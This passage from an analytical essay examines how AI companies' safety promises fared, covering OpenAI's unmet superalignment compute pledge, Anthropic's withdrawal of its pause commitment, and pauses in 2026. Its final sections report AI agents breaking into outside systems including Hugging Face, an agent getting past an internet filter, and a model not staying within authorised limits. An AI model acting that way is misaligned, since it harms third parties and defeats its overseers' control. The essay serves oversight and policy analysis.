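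Without a voluntary scheme, the result may also be something worse than a well-designed law. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without settled rules the government will still get access to models, through private deals on changing terms, and may overreact after an attack. One of Axios's sources thought that an agreed scale for rating gaps in a model's safeguards might have prevented the export controls on Anthropic. These risks give companies a reason to want rules, but not necessarily voluntary ones. New York's experience shows that a binding law may not be obeyed. It also shows the value of requiring publication, because students could check online how few audits employers had posted. They could not check compliance with the White House framework this way, and whether they could do so for the accord will depend on what the six companies choose to publish.

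## The record of safety commitments made by AI company leaders

A safety promise from a company's leaders can fail because staff don't act on it or because the leaders withdraw it. Closer checks on staff can help with the first problem, but they do little to stop a chief executive from abandoning the promise, especially since the chief executive usually controls the checks.

OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research mostly failed in the first way, and Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards failed in the second.

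### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips.

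OpenAI's promise to give a safety team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 was unusually specific for a safety commitment, but it had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. If the compute came to 100 units, OpenAI could supply the 20 it owed as five a year for four years, or as one a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. Under the second schedule, a team that had received one unit by the summer of 2024 would have had no grounds for complaint. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count safety work done elsewhere in the company towards the 20 per cent.

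Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. They said that Bob McGrew, the head of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

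The team also lost its sponsor, Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage then got worse because nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for more. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence can explain only part of it.

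Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other research groups, as Goldman (2024) also reported. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasised testing models in development over theorising about future ones. That may be a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had supplied the chips.

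The people who refused were executives just below Altman, not junior staff. Carrying out the promise fell to whoever controlled the chip budget, and those people had other uses for every chip. Scarcity is a weak excuse, since the promise of a fifth was about how to divide something scarce. This counts as a failure of implementation because the public promise stood while the budgets contradicted it. If Altman knew about the refusals and let them stand, he also withdrew the promise without announcing it.

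### Staff who cannot stop a launch

Safety staff also need others to give them time before a product launch. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed employees who work on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and other possible harms. Few of these interviews concern the catastrophic risks that OpenAI's team studied, but the employees also depended on people they could not overrule.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Most said their employers acted only under pressure from outside, and some tried to create that pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if journalists found out. A data scientist who had seen ethical problems said more senior people made the decisions. At a workshop on the early findings,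 several groups recommended a power to veto AI systems regardless of commercial considerations.

Ethics staff still lacked authority as companies created more official posts. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. The ethics staff's colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help. But companies rewarded launches, and ethics staff could rarely put a number on a harm that had not happened. Frequent reorganisations also separated them from colleagues they had just won over. Anyone who raised a problem that might delay a launch took a personal risk.

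Much of this is not resistance in the sense used here. A product manager may agree with the ethics team and launch anyway because her bonus depends on the launch date. Like the benefits department with its ten-day payment target, she has two instructions from above and will be punished for missing only one.

Formal procedures seem to help. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people and found that ethics staff made their practices last by building them into product release processes and reusable tools. The staff still lacked authority over the products. They could get changes made by presenting a problem as a legal risk or a quality defect, but had little success with harms that were neither.

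Some staff do resist. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers worked with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt a responsible-AI process. They had planned to improve the tools, but after about 22 hours of observation they concluded that practitioners' disconnection from the process and resistance to it were the more pressing problem. The organisation's situation is similar to that of a minister who imposes a testing order, but the study covers only one organisation and includes only five formal interviews.

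Leaders' attention may make a large difference. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combined 25 interviews with a survey of more than 300 people in product management and found that leadership commitment and company principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. That is the largest effect in the survey, not a typical one. It may also be overstated if managers who already take care are more likely to notice that their leaders approve.

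*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of such research, finds that the work has become more professional and routine, but that practitioners often still lack expertise, training and organisational support. The interviews are mostly with people who do this work. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to recruit 25 interviewees, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements. The research seldom includes the reasons of managers who launched despite an objection, some of whom may have been right.

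### Scoring the promises to the White House

Few outsiders can interview a company's staff, so most have to use what it publishes to judge whether it has kept its promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

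The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Anthropic second with 80. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that signed that September. The first seven had only slightly longer to act, so they may have signed early because they were already doing more of what they were committing to.

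Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them before discussing the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, which means many items were hard to judge. This is partly because the commitments are vague. For example, it is not obvious what a company must do to "advance privacy".

Some of the averages need careful reading. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models of that kind and could pass without doing anything. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. Either figure would be the lowest average. They differ only because the text gives Palantir zero and the table gives it full marks.

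A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, it may have ignored the commitment, or its leaders may have quietly dropped it. The scores cannot distinguish between the last two, which are different kinds of failure. A pass can also be misleading. Meta passed the item on protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

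Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports to be fair to the companies, so Kahn's article could not affect OpenAI's score, even though it had appeared seven months before their cut-off. OpenAI came first in the study while facing detailed allegations that it had broken its best-known safety promise. However, it failed the item on empowering trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection passed.

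### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

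The policy had some effect on what staff did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also adjusted the rules. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, admits that it finished one set of tests three days late in 2024. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it also changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Both changes were defensible, and both made the policy easier to comply with.

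The withdrawal came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. Its published safety goals for other situations are "not hard commitments".

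Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be no safer. It also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Tests could not establish whether its models had crossed the thresholds. For example, the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models had come out by the time they finished. Governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped, and RAND judged the strongest security the company might need to be "currently not possible".

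Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. This is a fair argument for reversing a promise openly rather than diluting it, because outsiders can at least see a reversal. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments.

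The news site Transformer headlined its February 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics have a strong reply to the argument about competition: a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, and the new version no longer promises a pause in those conditions. Its requirement for evidence about every competitor is also hard to meet. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of proving that it has contained the risk, the chance that all four do so is 24 per cent.

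The timing of the change adds to the suspicion, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had said it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company also acknowledged that it had not yet faced a situation in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, so it withdrew the promise before it had been tested.

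Anthropic would probably lose little of its position by pausing for a few weeks, but waiting for security that no company can yet build might take years. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause than a short one, and Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause briefly.

The new version added checks that require Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, have outside experts review the report in certain cases, and commission a roughly annual review of whether the company followed its own procedures. However, the chief executive and a designated safety officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust meant to keep the company to its mission. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to ask for outside reviews, but it has no stated veto over changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling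 Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, its fifth version in under five months.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

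| Company | What happened first | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | One kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training tasks for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
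| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The model's planned October release |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced OpenAI's second pause to an incident on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the same pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had shelved a release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

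These decisions were expensive, and they are real evidence against the view that AI companies will never slow down for safety, but they are weaker evidence that mandates hold. A mandate holds when a rule written in advance makes a company stop, and most of these pauses look more like leaders reacting to events. The training pauses came after agents had already misbehaved. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that the old ones had not dealt with the problem. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not require a pause after a break-in, although the company had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Leaders also had reasons beyond safety, since a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September.

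An earlier OpenAI decision is closer to a mandate. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). In September it confirmed the critical rating and, within days, released the model with its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted. Whether the framework held therefore depends on how well those restrictions work.

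The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may be the best example, because OpenAI withheld a product from the public over the results of internal tests. The decision shows a mandate at work if OpenAI had settled beforehand what result would block a release. If executives decided after seeing the results, it shows that they were cautious that month, a few days after an embarrassing incident. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since one that ignores its limits is a poor product.

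The pauses show that chief executives can get staff to stop work quickly when they want to, which makes it harder to blame the failure of the 20 per cent pledge on staff whom nobody could control. But stopping a training run is easier to enforce than giving one team a fifth of the chips, because managers have to allocate the chips again in every budget. The Rajasthan police reforms that needed daily cooperation probably faded for the same reason.

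In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to coordinate the speed of AI development. This is consistent with his company's case against pausing alone. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month also called for outside auditors. People with that access could notice if a request for chips was refused or if a test's pass mark was changed after the results came in. The public would learn of this only if the companies let them publish their findings.
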